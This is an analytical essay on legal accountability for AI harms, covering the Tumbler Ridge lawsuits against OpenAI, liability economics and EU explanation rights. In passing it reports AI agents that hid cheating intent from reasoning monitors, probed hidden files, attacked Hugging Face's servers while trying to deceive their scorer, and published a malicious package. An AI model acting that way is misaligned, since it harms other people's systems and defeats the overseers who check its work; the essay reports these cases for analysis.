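Awareness of a risk is hard to prove unless someone wrote it down. If an engineer emails a manager to ask whether a new agent could reach the live database, and the manager approves the launch without replying, the email shows that the engineer saw the risk and suggests that the manager did too. Until internal auditors find that email, the company can say that nobody thought of the danger. Once they find it, the case against the manager is stronger and may move from negligence towards recklessness.

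However, careful people have doubts all the time, so having one does not prove fault. Reviewers have to ask what people did about the doubt. If the manager had tested the agent's access, found it blocked and recorded why the remaining risk was acceptable, the same exchange would be good evidence of care.

An AI agent's reasoning text can also contain doubts, as Mythos 5's did before it published its malicious package. But those doubts don't show that any person knew of the risk unless someone read them in time.

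If written doubts can be used in court, people have a reason not to write them down. In his 2024 ruling that Google had illegally maintained a monopoly in search, Judge Amit Mehta criticised how far the company had gone to avoid leaving a paper trail. Google had deleted staff chats after 24 hours by default, and employees had copied lawyers into emails that did not really seek legal advice. *When Agents Act Unwatched* cites work by Chappidi and colleagues, who also found that keeping records for accountability can provoke resistance inside organisations.

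Even a conscientious analysis can count against a company. W. Kip Viscusi found in 2000 that people eligible for jury service gave companies little credit for weighing the costs and benefits of a safety measure before rejecting it, and sometimes punished them more for having done so. A company might decide it is safer to skip the analysis, which would leave its customers worse off.

Something similar can happen with models. Bowen Baker and colleagues at OpenAI reported in 2025 that when they penalised a model for revealing in its reasoning that it intended to cheat, the model learned to leave the intention out and often kept cheating.

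### Should the law protect internal reviews?

Attorney–client privilege is one way American law reduces the pressure to stay silent. It lets a company withhold what its employees tell its lawyers in order to get legal advice, as the Supreme Court confirmed in *Upjohn Co. v. United States* (1981). The privilege doesn't cover the underlying facts, so an engineer can still be made to testify about what the agent did.

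Sending a review through a law firm doesn't guarantee secrecy. After a hacker stole customer data from the bank Capital One in 2019, the bank's lawyers oversaw a report by the security company Mandiant. In 2020 a federal court ordered Capital One to hand the report over, because the bank would have commissioned a similar report for business reasons anyway.

Under Rule 407 of the Federal Rules of Evidence, if a company takes a measure after an accident that would have made the harm less likely, the injured party can't use that measure to prove negligence or a defective design. They can use it for other purposes, such as showing that a precaution was feasible if the company denies it. Many federal courts have held that the rule covers the repair but not the investigation that led to it.

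One reason for the rule is that a company may hesitate to fix a danger if a jury will treat the fix as an admission of fault. Another is that the fix is poor evidence of fault. The notes to the rule quote a Victorian judge who rejected the idea that "because the world gets wiser as it gets older, therefore it was foolish before". A jury that hears about the fix is also likely to judge with hindsight.

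Critics of the rule argue that it keeps relevant evidence from juries and may have little effect on safety, since a company that leaves a known danger in place risks more accidents and lawsuits. The California Supreme Court accepted a version of this argument in *Ault v. International Harvester* (1974) and refused to apply the state's equivalent rule to claims that don't require fault.

The federal Patient Safety and Quality Improvement Act of 2005 offers a compromise from medicine. Hospitals can send their analyses of mistakes to special safety organisations, and plaintiffs generally can't obtain those analyses, but the patient's medical record stays available. A similar law for AI could protect a company's later analysis while letting the people harmed see the transcript and any warnings staff gave before the harm. Protecting those warnings too would hide much of the evidence that separates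 an honest mistake from a risk someone knowingly took.

### OpenAI and the Tumbler Ridge shooting

On 10 February 2026, 18-year-old Jesse Van Rootselaar killed her mother and half-brother at home in Tumbler Ridge, a small town in northern British Columbia. She then killed five pupils and an educational assistant at the local secondary school, and then herself. The Government of British Columbia (2026) says 27 other people were wounded. OpenAI had closed her ChatGPT account eight months earlier without telling the police.

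Ann O'Leary (2026), OpenAI's vice-president of global policy, described that decision in a letter to Canada's AI minister, Evan Solomon. In June 2025 an automated system detected the account and passed it to human reviewers, who had to decide whether the user had broken the rules and whether to refer her to the police. OpenAI banned the account but made no referral, because it had not identified the "credible and imminent planning" that its policy required.

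OpenAI's staff had disagreed about whether to alert the Canadian police. About a dozen employees discussed it and management decided against it, according to a Wall Street Journal report cited in The Decoder's *OpenAI staff debated alerting Canadian police about violent ChatGPT logs*. The plaintiffs now suing OpenAI say that two employees who reviewed the account believed the threat was credible and recommended contacting the authorities, McIntyre (2026) reports in *OpenAI asks judge to throw out Tumbler Ridge shooting lawsuits*.

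Who rejected that recommendation is in dispute. Complaints filed in September allege that the company's global affairs team, which handles public relations and is led by Chris Lehane, rejected it, and that the chief executive, Sam Altman, ratified the decision. OpenAI's chief strategy officer, Jason Kwon, told NPR that it was "absolutely false" that Lehane had been involved, and denied that politics or public relations had played any part. In the statement quoted in Bond's *New lawsuits claim OpenAI execs put image ahead of safety* (2026), Kwon does not say whether the investigators had recommended a referral.

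#### Was the decision reasonable in June 2025?

OpenAI said it had set a high threshold because excessive enforcement can distress a young person and their family, for example if police arrive unannounced, according to Global News' *Tumbler Ridge shooter’s ChatGPT activity flagged internally 7 months before tragedy* (2026). Michael Geist, a law professor at the University of Ottawa, has also warned that a lower, mandatory threshold could harm privacy, and compared it to asking Google to monitor people's emails and report on them.

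To judge the threshold fairly, a reviewer would need to know how many other accounts looked just as alarming in June 2025 and came to nothing. O'Leary's letter doesn't include that number. If, for illustration, one such account in 1,000 belonged to a future killer, referring all 1,000 would mean 999 police inquiries into people who would never have attacked anyone. That might still be worthwhile because the possible loss is so great, but the company's choice was much harder than it looks to a reviewer who considers only Van Rootselaar's account.

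OpenAI was also applying a threshold it had set itself. CIPPIC, a Canadian legal clinic, points out that companies decide for themselves whether to report such users and face no enforceable consequences when they get it wrong. Following an internal policy is some evidence that a company took care, but the company may have been careless in writing the policy.

According to Infobae's *OpenAI pidió a un juez que desestime 41 demandas por el tiroteo* (2026), OpenAI has argued in court that none of more than 10,000 messages mentioned the school, and that use of the account fell from about 30 messages a day between January and October 2025 to about three from November. This may help the company argue that nobody could have foreseen this particular attack. It does less to justify the decision in June, because citing the November drop relies on hindsight that the reviewers did not have.

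The shooter may have discussed a different target on the first account. The magazine Mother Jones reported that OpenAI banned the account over a discussion of an attack on a well-known shopping mall, according to Global News' *OpenAI loses bid to keep Tumbler Ridge shooter’s ChatGPT logs secret*. If so, the reviewers had seen more than general talk of violence, though that alone wouldn't make the threat imminent.

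#### What OpenAI changed

Van Rootselaar had opened a second account after the ban. OpenAI's system for catching returning users missed it, and the company found it only after the police released her name. O'Leary promised better detection, a direct contact for Canadian police and further work on the criteria for referrals.

She also wrote that OpenAI had already made its criteria more flexible, to allow for users who might be dangerous without discussing a target, a method and a time. Under the new criteria, the company would refer the June account if it discovered the account today. For the reason the Victorian judge gave, that concession does not show the old criteria were negligent.

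Rule 407, however, covers only measures taken after the harm, so it would not protect a change made before the shooting. O'Leary wrote, 16 days after the attack, that OpenAI had brought in experts to refine the criteria "several months ago", which suggests that at least some of the work came before the attack. *OpenAI says Tumbler Ridge shooter would be flagged to police today* reports that Global News asked exactly when the new criteria took effect and got no answer. If the criteria changed before the attack, that would also raise the question of why OpenAI had not applied them to accounts it had recently banned.

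In March, Solomon asked OpenAI to take that kind of second look at every message it had flagged in the past year (Osman, 2026, *Ottawa demands OpenAI revisit ChatGPT messages flagged for safety reasons*). He said Altman had agreed, but an OpenAI spokesperson did not specifically confirm this to BetaKit (*OpenAI sets new safety standards following Solomon meeting*). Solomon said that by April, Canada's AI safety institute had access to OpenAI's protocols and was working on a report (Narcity, 2026, *AI safety institute looking at OpenAI protocols*).

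Altman apologised to the town in April for not alerting the police and wrote of its "irreversible loss". British Columbia's premier, David Eby, called the apology necessary but "grossly insufficient" (Quiroz-Gutierrez, 2026, *Sam Altman apologizes to Canadian town where OpenAI failed to alert police*).

#### The lawsuits

The cases are before Judge Jacqueline Scott Corley in the federal court for the Northern District of California.

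| Date in 2026 | Step |
|---|---|
| March | The family of Maya Gebala, a badly injured 12-year-old, sues OpenAI in Canada |
| April | Seven families sue in California, including the Gebalas, whose new suit replaces the Canadian one |
| 2 September | People who were at the school file 30 more complaints |
| September | OpenAI asks the court to dismiss the cases so that they can go ahead in British Columbia; the province files its own suit in California |
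| 18 November | OpenAI and Altman ask for the dismissal of all 41 suits |
| 3 December | Corley orders the release of the chat logs |
| 8 December | Date set for unsealing them |
| 17 December | Hearing set on whether the cases belong in British Columbia |

Harrison Dupré's *OpenAI Hit With Barrage of Lawsuits Over Failure to Report School Shooter* describes the spring suits. Moon's *OpenAI faces lawsuit from British Columbia over Tumbler Ridge shooting* (2026) describes the province's suit, and Weichel's *OpenAI asks U.S. court to dismiss Tumbler Ridge mass shooting lawsuits* (2026) describes the September motions.

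The plaintiffs accuse OpenAI of making a "conscious decision" not to warn anyone. In a passage of the complaints quoted in The Straits Times' *OpenAI faces new lawsuits linked to Tumbler Ridge mass shooting* (2026), they allege that either the risk of deaths "never factored into the calculation" or the company considered that risk acceptable to protect its brand. The first possibility resembles negligence and the second recklessness. If California's law on punitive damages applies, the allegation that Altman ratified the decision is especially important because he is an officer of the company.

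OpenAI's main defence is that it had no duty to warn the police and that the First Amendment protects conversations with chatbots as it protects books and video games. Mark Stacey, whose wife died at the school, relies on a California precedent that requires psychotherapists to protect people whom their patients threaten, and argues that ChatGPT played a similar role for some users. OpenAI replies that neither it nor ChatGPT is a licensed psychotherapist. If Corley agrees that there was no duty, the negligence claims that depend on one will fail even if the decision in June 2025 was unreasonable.

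OpenAI also tried to keep the chat logs sealed, citing privacy law and the police investigation. Corley found that the company had not given compelling reasons, and noted that neither the police nor the province had asked for secrecy, according to CityNews' *U.S. judge orders release of Tumbler Ridge shooter’s ChatGPT conversations* (2026). She allowed narrow redactions, for example of advice on making weapons.

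The logs can show what information the reviewers had, but not how they interpreted it. *British Columbia Says OpenAI Shooting Suit Must Stay In US* (Capriel, 2026) reports that the province counts the logs and OpenAI's internal review records among the most important evidence. The review records could show whether the people who decided against a referral had read the reviewers' warning, and what reasons they gave for rejecting it. OpenAI may be able to withhold some of these records as privileged if its lawyers advised on that decision.

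## Does the prospect of later judgement change behaviour beforehand?

The best argument for judging actions after the fact is that people who expect to pay for a harm have a reason to prevent it, even if no court could repair it. A verdict in the Tumbler Ridge lawsuits cannot help the people who died, but it might change what another company does when its reviewers are worried about a user. Judging afterwards also lets companies choose their own precautions, which is useful when lawmakers know little about how AI agents work.

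### What a precaution is worth to a company

Suppose a company that runs an AI agent can spend $500,000 a year on a precaution that cuts the yearly chance of a $100 million loss to other people from 1 per cent to 0.2 per cent. The precaution is worth buying because it reduces the expected yearly loss by $800,000, from $1 million to $200,000. A company that has to pay for the whole loss will buy it out of self-interest.

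A company with only $20 million can't pay more than that, however much harm it does. The precaution saves it $160,000 in expectation, so it does without. A richer company that expects to be caught only half the time saves $400,000 and also does without. In general, a company that cares only about money takes a precaution if

B < q × r × min(L, A)

where B is the cost of the precaution, r the reduction in the probability of the loss, L the size of the loss, A the most the company can pay, and q the chance that it will have to pay if the loss occurs.

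| Company | What the precaution saves it | Does it buy? |
|---|---|---|
| Always pays in full | $800,000 | Yes |
| Can pay only $20 million | $160,000 | No |
| Expects to be caught half the time | $400,000 | No |
| Can pay $80 million and expects to be caught 70% of the time | $448,000 | No |

The last company would have bought the precaution if it had held only one of its two advantages over the people it might harm. Higher damages can make up for a low chance of being caught. If the company that expects to escape half the time had to pay double, the precaution would again be worth $800,000 to it. But doubling the damages makes no difference to a company that can't pay the original amount. Economists call such a company judgment-proof.

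In *Liability for Harm versus Regulation of Safety* (1984), Steven Shavell, an economist at Harvard Law School, used this kind of reasoning to compare liability, which makes companies pay after a harm, with regulation, which sets rules for them beforehand. He identified four factors that affect which works better.

- **Who knows more about the risk.** Liability works well when companies know more than the government, because it gives them a reason to use what they know. AI developers usually do know more. OpenAI could see from its own training records that its agents had learned to probe hidden files, and a regulator without those records could not.
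- **Whether the company can pay.** If it can't, regulation has the advantage.
- **Whether it might escape being sued.** Victims may not know who harmed them, or each may have lost too little to sue. Hugging Face could not tell whose agents had attacked it until OpenAI got in touch.
- **Administrative cost.** A lawsuit is expensive, but only people who have suffered harm bring one. A regulator has to spend money on safe companies as well as dangerous ones.

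These factors mostly favour liability when a large, well-run company's agent wrongly refunds a customer. But the second factor can outweigh the rest when an agent might cause a disaster costing more than its developer is worth.

The two approaches can also support each other. In *A Model of the Socially Optimal Use of Liability and Regulation*, also from 1984, Shavell showed that neither alone generally produces the right precautions, because the regulator doesn't know how dangerous each company is and companies discount harms they might not have to pay for. Using both is usually better, since regulation can set a minimum for everyone while liability gives the more dangerous companies a reason to exceed it.

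Evidence from outside AI suggests that liability changes behaviour, though not always usefully. Alma Cohen and Rajeev Dehejia (2004) estimated that no-fault laws, which limit drivers' liability for accidents, increased road deaths by about 6 per cent in the American states that adopted them. Michael Frakes and Jonathan Gruber (2019) found that hospitals in the US military health system spent about 5 per cent less on patients who could not sue over their treatment than on those who could, and that the lower spending did no measurable harm to patients' health. Some of what doctors did under threat of a lawsuit apparently protected only the doctors. An AI company could similarly protect itself by adding confirmation prompts that users click through without reading.

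Deterrence also requires somebody to notice the risk. Knight Capital already had a strong financial reason to prevent its trading failure, which cost it more than $460 million, far more than the SEC's later penalty of $12 million. Nobody at Knight had weighed the danger and decided to accept it, so a larger penalty might have done little unless it had led the company to look for such dangers.

### Strict liability and insurance

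Under strict liability, a company pays for harm even if it took reasonable care, which affects whether it should run the agent at all. Even with the $500,000 precaution, the agent in the example causes an expected loss of $200,000 a year, so its full cost is $700,000. Suppose it earns the company $600,000 a year. Under negligence, the company would buy the precaution, keep $100,000 a year and leave its customers or the public with the remaining risk. Under strict liability, it would lose $100,000 a year on average, so it would switch the agent off.

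Under strict liability, a jury also doesn't have to decide whether the company should have foreseen the accident, the question on which Kamin and Rachlinski's participants showed strong hindsight bias. Strict liability also gives companies a reason to look for precautions that no court would have thought to require.

American courts already apply strict liability to "abnormally dangerous" activities such as blasting, which are uncommon and can create large risks for other people even when done carefully. In *Your AI Breaks It?*, Gabriel Weil, a law professor at Touro University, argues for treating the development of frontier AI (the most advanced systems) in much the same way. The comparison fits developers better than the businesses that use their products, because training a frontier model is still uncommon, while using AI is now common.

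One objection is that a developer would pay for all the harm its model does but collect only part of the benefit. If a free model helps thousands of small charities and seriously injures one person, the developer pays for the injury and receives nothing from the charities. It may then withhold a model that does more good than harm. This objection is strong for a free research tool, and weaker for an agent that a company sells at a price close to what it is worth to customers.

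Strict liability doesn't help if the company can't pay, but compulsory insurance might. Suppose the law requires the company with $20 million to insure itself for the full $100 million. Before the insurer's own costs and profit, a fair premium would be $1 million a year without the precaution and $200,000 with it. The company now saves $800,000 in premiums by spending $500,000 on the precaution, so it buys it.

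This works only if the insurer can tell whether the company has taken the precaution. If it can't, the premium is the same with or without the precaution, and the company has less reason to be careful than if it were uninsured, because someone else will pay. Cohen and Dehejia found signs of this in traffic deaths, which rose as compulsory insurance reduced the number of uninsured drivers. Insurers must also be willing to sell the cover. In November 2025 the Financial Times reported that insurers including AIG and W. R. Berkley had asked American regulators to let them exclude AI-related claims from some policies.

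### Punitive damages for near misses

No insurer could cover a catastrophe that destroyed much of the economy, and there might be no working court to hear the claims. Weil, in *Tort Law as a Tool for Mitigating Catastrophic Risk from Artificial Intelligence*, thinks most of the expected harm from AI comes from such disasters. Ordinary liability therefore gives developers far too little reason to be cautious.

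His solution is to charge developers for the risk of catastrophe in advance, through punitive damages in smaller cases. When an AI system causes a harm that a court can compensate, and the same failure might have caused a catastrophe, the developer would pay for both the actual harm and the larger risk it took.

Here is a simplified version with made-up numbers. A company's agents have a 1 in 100,000 chance each year of causing an uninsurable loss of $1 trillion, which is an expected loss of $10 million a year. The same weakness has a 1 in 100 chance each year of causing a near miss. To make the company bear the expected loss, a court would have to charge it

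$10 million ÷ 0.01 = $1 billion

for each near miss, on top of compensation. A company that expects such a bill should be willing to spend up to $10 million a year on removing the weakness, provided that it could actually pay $1 billion.

American law doesn't currently allow this. According to Weil's *Tort Law Can Play an Important Role in Mitigating AI Risk*, plaintiffs generally have to prove negligence, and courts can award punitive damages only in limited circumstances. The Supreme Court also said in *State Farm v. Campbell* (2003) that few punitive awards of more than nine times the compensation would be constitutional. If the near miss in the example did $5 million of damage, the punitive award would be 200 times the compensation.

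Developers might also respond by preventing near misses without making a catastrophe any less likely. That would be worse than doing nothing, because it would remove the warnings. Weil acknowledges this danger, and his proposal would allow punitive damages only to the extent that the cheapest way to further reduce the smaller harm would also reduce the catastrophic risk.

The attack on Hugging Face shows how hard that condition could be to apply. OpenAI could have prevented that attack cheaply by blocking its agents from reaching Hugging Face's servers, but the agents would have been no less inclined to break into other systems. A court would award little for one of the most alarming AI incidents so far if it treated the block as the cheapest fix, but could award a great deal if it treated better containment as the relevant fix.

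The court would also have to estimate how likely a much worse outcome had been. The agreement between OpenAI and its outside investigators excluded that question, and courts have no established way of answering it. Two honest experts could easily differ by a factor of 100, which would turn a $1 billion award into $10 million or $100 billion.

According to Weil, though, most of his critics doubt either that AI poses a catastrophic risk or that a legislature would ever pass such a law. Matthew van der Merwe, Ketan Ramakrishnan and Markus Anderljung argued in Lawfare for a smaller role for liability, mostly filling gaps until proper regulation arrives. Weil (2024), in *Tort Law Should Be the Centerpiece of AI Governance*, replied that liability deals directly with the central problem, that developers impose risks on other people without paying for them.

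His proposal now includes a requirement that applies before any harm, however. A Harvard College (2026) notice for his February talk describes strict liability, punitive damages and compulsory insurance that increases with a model's dangerous capabilities. A developer that could not find an insurer would presumably have to wait, as it would for a regulator's permission.

### The law in December 2026

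The European Union is about to make strict liability for AI much more common. Its new Product Liability Directive applies to products that reach the market from 9 December 2026, according to Reed Smith's *EU Product Liability Directive* (2026). Older products stay under the 1985 rules, although Jones Day's *The Revised EU Product Liability Directive* notes that a substantial modification or update may bring one under the new rules. That could happen quickly for AI systems, which companies update often.

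Legal 500's *Your Software Is About To Become A “Product”* (2026) sets out the main changes. The directive treats software, including cloud software, as a product and the provider of an AI system as its manufacturer. An injured person must prove that the product was defective and caused the damage, but not that anyone was careless. The manufacturer is still liable if a hacker exploited a weakness in the product.

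Victims of AI systems often can't show what went wrong because the company holds the records. Under the directive, a court can order the company to disclose evidence once the victim has made a plausible case. If the company refuses, the court presumes that the product was defective. It can also presume a defect or a causal link when technical complexity makes proof excessively difficult, though the company may rebut the presumption. These rules raise q, the chance that a company pays for the harm it does. The directive does less about A, because it doesn't require companies to carry insurance.

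The directive also leaves out many of the harms that AI agents have caused so far. Only individuals can claim, and they can claim for lost data only if they did not use it for professional purposes. PocketOS could not have claimed for its database even if it had been a European company. The directive excludes purely financial losses too, so it wouldn't help a passenger misled by a chatbot about a fare, or a person wrongly refused a benefit by an AI system.

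In most countries, manufacturers can still avoid liability by proving that nobody could have discovered the defect, given the scientific and technical knowledge of the time. Similar reasoning cleared the anaesthetist in *Roe*. The defence may matter a great deal for AI, because a developer might use it when a model does something that no known test would have revealed. The directive lets countries remove the defence, and Reed Smith reports that Finland will continue to exclude it.

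Each member state has to write the directive into its own law, and many are late. By August, only Hungary, Croatia and Lithuania had finished. Ireland, where many American technology companies have their European headquarters, had not published even a draft by 4 December, according to Matheson's *The New EU Product Liability Directive* (2026), although the Irish government said it would meet the deadline. In a country that misses the deadline, a victim generally can't rely on the directive against a private company and has to use existing national law.

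A second European law would have covered some of the harms that the directive leaves out. The European Commission proposed the AI Liability Directive in 2022 to make it easier to prove claims based on fault, such as a claim by someone rejected by a biased recruitment system. The Commission formally withdrew the proposal in the second half of 2025, amid worries about over-regulation (Micallef Grimaud, 2026, *The EU's Approach To AI Liability*). Such claims now depend on each country's ordinary law. In Britain, the Law Commission proposed in October 2026 to extend strict product liability to software and AI, but it doesn't expect to publish its final report until late 2027.

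In the United States, state law mostly governs liability for accidents, and proposals in Congress have gone in opposite directions. The AI LEAD Act, which Senators Dick Durbin and Josh Hawley introduced in September 2025, would classify AI systems as products and let people sue developers in federal court over defective designs or inadequate warnings. The RISE Act, which Senator Cynthia Lummis introduced three months earlier, would protect developers from some lawsuits when doctors, lawyers and other professionals use their systems, as long as the developers publish certain information about their models. Each bill will lapse in early January 2027 unless the present Congress passes it.

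California has ruled out the defence that an AI system acted autonomously, but has left the rest of its negligence law in place. A 2025 Rhode Island bill, S 358, was closer to Weil's approach. It would have made developers strictly liable to non-users when the system did something that would count as negligence or an intentional wrong if a person did it.

### Thinking before and after a commitment

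Deterrence theory assumes that people who expect to answer for a decision will think about it more carefully. *Accounting for the effects of accountability* (Lerner and Tetlock, 1999) reviewed the experiments on this and found that it happens only under certain conditions. People are most likely to think self-critically if they learn, before forming an opinion, that they will have to justify themselves to an audience whose views they don't know. It also helps if the audience is well informed, has a legitimate reason to ask, wants accuracy, and cares more about how they reached the decision than how it turned out. In an interview in *The Tricky Psychology of Holding Government Accountable* (Beck, 2017), Tetlock said that most forms of accountability don't improve judgement.

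An earlier experiment shows how much timing matters. In *Social and Cognitive Strategies for Coping With Accountability*, Tetlock, Skitka and Boettger (1989) asked 325 people about four political issues, including capital punishment. Some expected their answers to stay anonymous, and others expected to justify their opinions to another participant. Half wrote down their thoughts before recording a position, and half afterwards. Coders then scored the thoughts from 1 to 7 for complexity, with higher scores for seeing several sides of an issue and connecting them.

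| Whom participants expected to answer to | Thoughts written before taking a position | Thoughts written after taking a position |
|---|---|---|
| Nobody | 1.56 | 1.64 |
| Someone whose views they did not know | 2.05 | 1.39 |
| A liberal | 1.66 | 1.32 |
| A conservative | 1.76 | 1.47 |

Being accountable to a stranger made people think in more complex ways if they had not yet taken a position, and in simpler ways if they had. Those who had already taken a position mostly listed reasons why they were right. People who had not yet taken a position but knew the audience's views tended to move towards those views instead.

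All the accountable participants knew from the start that they would have to explain themselves, so advance notice alone wasn't enough. The differences are also small on a seven-point scale, and complex thoughts aren't necessarily correct. Still, the result weakens the case for relying on lawsuits to make companies think. A plaintiff's lawyer has very predictable views, starts from a bad outcome, and asks about a product the company released long ago. A committee that questions engineers before a launch, without revealing what it would like to hear, comes much closer to the conditions that help.

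After a decision goes badly, accountability can make people less candid, even with themselves. Markman and Tetlock (2000) gave participants an investment decision that failed for reasons nobody could have foreseen. Those who had to account for it were especially likely to say they couldn't have known and to play down how much control they had. Their excuse was true in that experiment, but people under scrutiny have every reason to offer it when it is false. A reviewer will often hear it from the manager who approved an agent's launch.

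What the reviewer measures also changes behaviour. *Structuring Accountability Systems in Organizations* (Tetlock and Mellers, 2011) compares judging people by their results with judging them by how they worked. When the food company Heinz paid managers bonuses only if earnings rose each year, some managers shifted the dates of shipments and paid in advance for services to meet the target. An AI company that has to pay for every recorded accident could similarly become reluctant to record accidents. If reviewers judge the process instead, staff may put their effort into paperwork that looks rigorous. Strict liability is closer to judging results and negligence to judging the process, so each is likely to encourage a different kind of evasion.

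Accountability seems to help some people who supervise machines. In *Accountability and Automation Bias* (2000), Linda Skitka, Kathleen Mosier and Mark Burdick had participants do simulated flight tasks with an automated aid that sometimes made mistakes. Participants who were accountable for their accuracy or overall performance caught more of the mistakes than those who were accountable for something else or not accountable at all. A company that wants its staff to check an agent's work should therefore probably hold them accountable for accuracy rather than for how many actions they approve per hour.

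### Who is deterred

A lawsuit can threaten developers and deployers, but not an AI agent. An agent behaves differently only if someone retrains it, changes its instructions or restricts what it can do, so the threat has to reach the people who can make those changes.

That is often several companies. Nannini, Smith and colleagues explain in *AI Agents Under EU Law* (2026) that the EU's AI Act places separate duties on the provider of the underlying model, the provider of the agent and the business that deploys it. If four companies contributed to the $100 million risk and each expected to pay a quarter of any loss, the $500,000 precaution would save each of them only $200,000. None would buy it alone, even though it would save them $800,000 together. They could share the cost, but they would first have to recognise the risk and agree who should act. The new Product Liability Directive lets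 a victim claim the full amount from any company that is liable, but the companies still have to divide the bill among themselves.

The employees who decide to launch an agent may not bear the cost if it causes harm. A manager who earns a bonus for a launch this year may have left by the time anyone sues, since the directive generally allows claims for up to ten years after a product reaches the market. Companies can reduce this problem by delaying part of the bonus.

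Even a company that badly wants to avoid liability may not know how to fix its model. Anthropic had strong reasons to stop Mythos 5 from attacking real systems, but it found no single root cause for the model's biased reasoning. If nobody has invented a training method that would fix the problem, the threat of liability can still lead the company to restrict the model's internet access or delay its release.

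A developer can also tell an agent that someone will review its work. Whether this helps depends on how the agent learned in training to respond to such warnings. The agents that attacked Hugging Face expected a scorer to check their methods and responded mainly by trying to find out how to deceive it.

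## What can be done for people already harmed?

Deterrence, where it works, protects people who have not yet been harmed, but someone whose benefit a machine has already stopped needs a remedy and usually has to seek it themselves. They must find out that a machine was involved, get an explanation, contest the decision, have it reversed, and then recover what they lost in the meantime. If 70 per cent of the people who reached each step completed it, only about 17 per cent would complete all five.

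The man who sued Air Canada over its chatbot's advice won compensation. But he knew he had been talking to a chatbot, he had kept a screenshot, and the advice was plainly wrong. Someone turned down for a flat because of an automated score may hear only that the landlord chose another applicant, and so never seek a remedy.

### The European rights to an explanation

In the European Union, Article 22 of the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) gives people the right not to be subject to a decision based solely on automated processing if it has legal or similarly significant effects on them. The exceptions are decisions that are necessary for a contract, that a law authorises with suitable safeguards, or to which the person has explicitly agreed. Under the contract and consent exceptions, the organisation must at least let the person have a human intervene, give their side and contest the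 decision. Article 15 lets people ask whether an organisation is making such decisions about them and obtain "meaningful information about the logic involved".

The word "solely" leaves a gap, because a company can have an employee approve whatever the computer recommends. The EU's Court of Justice narrowed this gap in its 2023 *SCHUFA* ruling. Arthur Cox's *How much information needs to be provided to data subjects* explains that an automated credit score now itself counts as a decision if another company "draws strongly" on it when dealing with the person.

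In *Dun & Bradstreet Austria* (2025), the Court of Justice of the European Union considered how much explanation Article 15 requires. A mobile phone operator had refused a €10-a-month contract to an Austrian customer, whom the judgment calls CK, because an automated assessment by the credit company Dun & Bradstreet rated her as not creditworthy. Yet the information Dun & Bradstreet gave CK suggested her credit standing was very good.

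CK complained to the Austrian data protection authority, which ordered Dun & Bradstreet to explain. The company went to court, arguing that a trade secret protected it from saying more. It lost in October 2019, and that decision became final. CK then asked the City of Vienna to enforce the decision. The city refused, saying Dun & Bradstreet had already done enough, although the company had told her nothing new since losing. She had to go back to court, and the Viennese court sent its questions to the Court of Justice.

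In February 2025 the Court held that people in CK's position have a right to an explanation of "the procedure and principles actually applied" to their data. A company can't meet this duty by handing over a complex formula or describing every step of the calculation, because neither is concise and intelligible. It might be enough to tell the person how far the result would have changed with different data. If the company claims a trade secret, it must show the material to a regulator or court, which decides how much the person may see. The Court rejected Austria's general rule against access in such cases.

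The words "actually applied" in effect require a faithful explanation. A lender that used a language model would find this hard to meet, because the model's own explanation of a refusal may give the wrong factors. The lender would get better evidence by rerunning the application with one fact changed, as researchers do when they resample an agent's actions.

CK won on the main point, but more than five years had passed since the Austrian ruling that was supposed to settle the matter. The Court of Justice only interprets EU law, so her case then had to go back to Vienna, where she stood to gain an explanation but not a phone contract.

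Article 86 of the *EU AI Act* also gives people the right to ask for a clear explanation of the part an AI system played in a decision and of the decision's main elements. The right applies to most uses the Act lists as high-risk, when the decision has legal or similarly significant effects and the person believes it harms their health, safety or fundamental rights. It covers decisions made "on the basis of" an AI system's output, so an organisation can't avoid it by having an employee make the final choice.

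It is not entirely clear when Article 86 starts to apply. Amendments in 2026 kept the Act's general date of 2 August 2026 and postponed only some obligations, according to SRD Rechtsanwälte's *Digital Omnibus AI*. The new date for high-risk systems in fields such as employment, education and access to essential services is 2 December 2027, according to Cuatrecasas' *Digital Omnibus on AI has been published*. Article 86 is in a different chapter from the main high-risk rules, so it has arguably applied since August 2026. However, the rules for deciding which systems count as high-risk seem to have been postponed too, so a person can safely rely on Article 86 only from December 2027.

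The right to ask about a decision is of little use to people who don't know that an AI system was involved. The Act also requires organisations to tell people when they use a high-risk system to make decisions about them. Digital Policy Alert's *European Commission announced Proposal for Digital Omnibus on AI Regulation* lists this duty among those whose start date the Commission's proposal would change. Until the duty applies, people depend mainly on the GDPR, which requires notice only of decisions that count as solely automated.

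### Is an explanation a remedy?

Technology law scholars Lilian Edwards and Michael Veale argued in *Slave to the Algorithm?* (2017) that a right to an explanation is probably not the remedy people are looking for. Most people lack the time, money and expertise to use one. An explanation also doesn't compensate them for what they lost, and an organisation can give a good one without changing its decision.

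The Court of Justice said the explanation exists mainly so that people can contest the decision. Someone who doesn't know why a lender rejected them can't tell whether to correct a wrong address, dispute an unpaid bill or give up. The Court also linked access to personal data to other rights, including the rights to correction and compensation.

This is a good reply when the explanation reveals a mistake that somebody has a duty to correct. It is weaker when the data is accurate and the person disagrees only with how much weight the system gave it. It also holds only if contesting a decision has some effect, and CK did not get the explanation even after a final court ruling.

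The two best-documented cases of mass harm from automated decisions come from Michigan and Australia. Both systems were simpler than modern AI. They compared records and applied fixed rules, so a competent official could have explained their mistakes in a few sentences, but the people they harmed still waited years for redress.

### Michigan's fraud accusations

From October 2013 to August 2015, Michigan's Unemployment Insurance Agency let a computer system called MiDAS decide whether people had claimed benefits fraudulently. The system automatically accused tens of thousands of residents, according to Bridge Michigan's *Michigan judge approves $20 million settlement for jobless claimants*. The state later acknowledged that nobody had double-checked the computer's conclusions, and that it had made things worse by automatically imposing large fines.

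MiDAS failed to reach many of the people it suspected of fraud. The plaintiffs in *Cahoo v. SAS Analytics*, a related federal case, said it sent questionnaires to accounts on the agency's website, where people who had found work and stopped claiming benefits had little reason to look. If they didn't answer within ten days, the system could find them guilty of fraud. Some learned of the accusation only when the state began taking their wages or tax refunds, after the deadline to appeal had passed.

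Claimants brought a class action, *Bauserman v. Unemployment Insurance Agency*, in 2015. A separate federal lawsuit ended in February 2017 with an agreement that the agency would make sure it had a basis for suspecting fraud before acting, according to the Detroit Free Press' *Suit settled over false fraud claims against Michigan's jobless* (2017). The agreement protected future claimants, but those in *Bauserman* were still arguing about whether the law entitled them to any money. The Michigan Supreme Court ruled that it did in the summer of 2022.

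In October 2022, Michigan agreed to pay $20 million to settle a civil rights class action. The state's attorney general, Dana Nessel, said in *State of Michigan Announces Settlement of Civil Rights Class Action* (2022) that she wanted fair compensation for people "falsely accused by their government". Claimants had until April 2023 to send in their forms, and a judge gave the settlement final approval on 29 January 2024.

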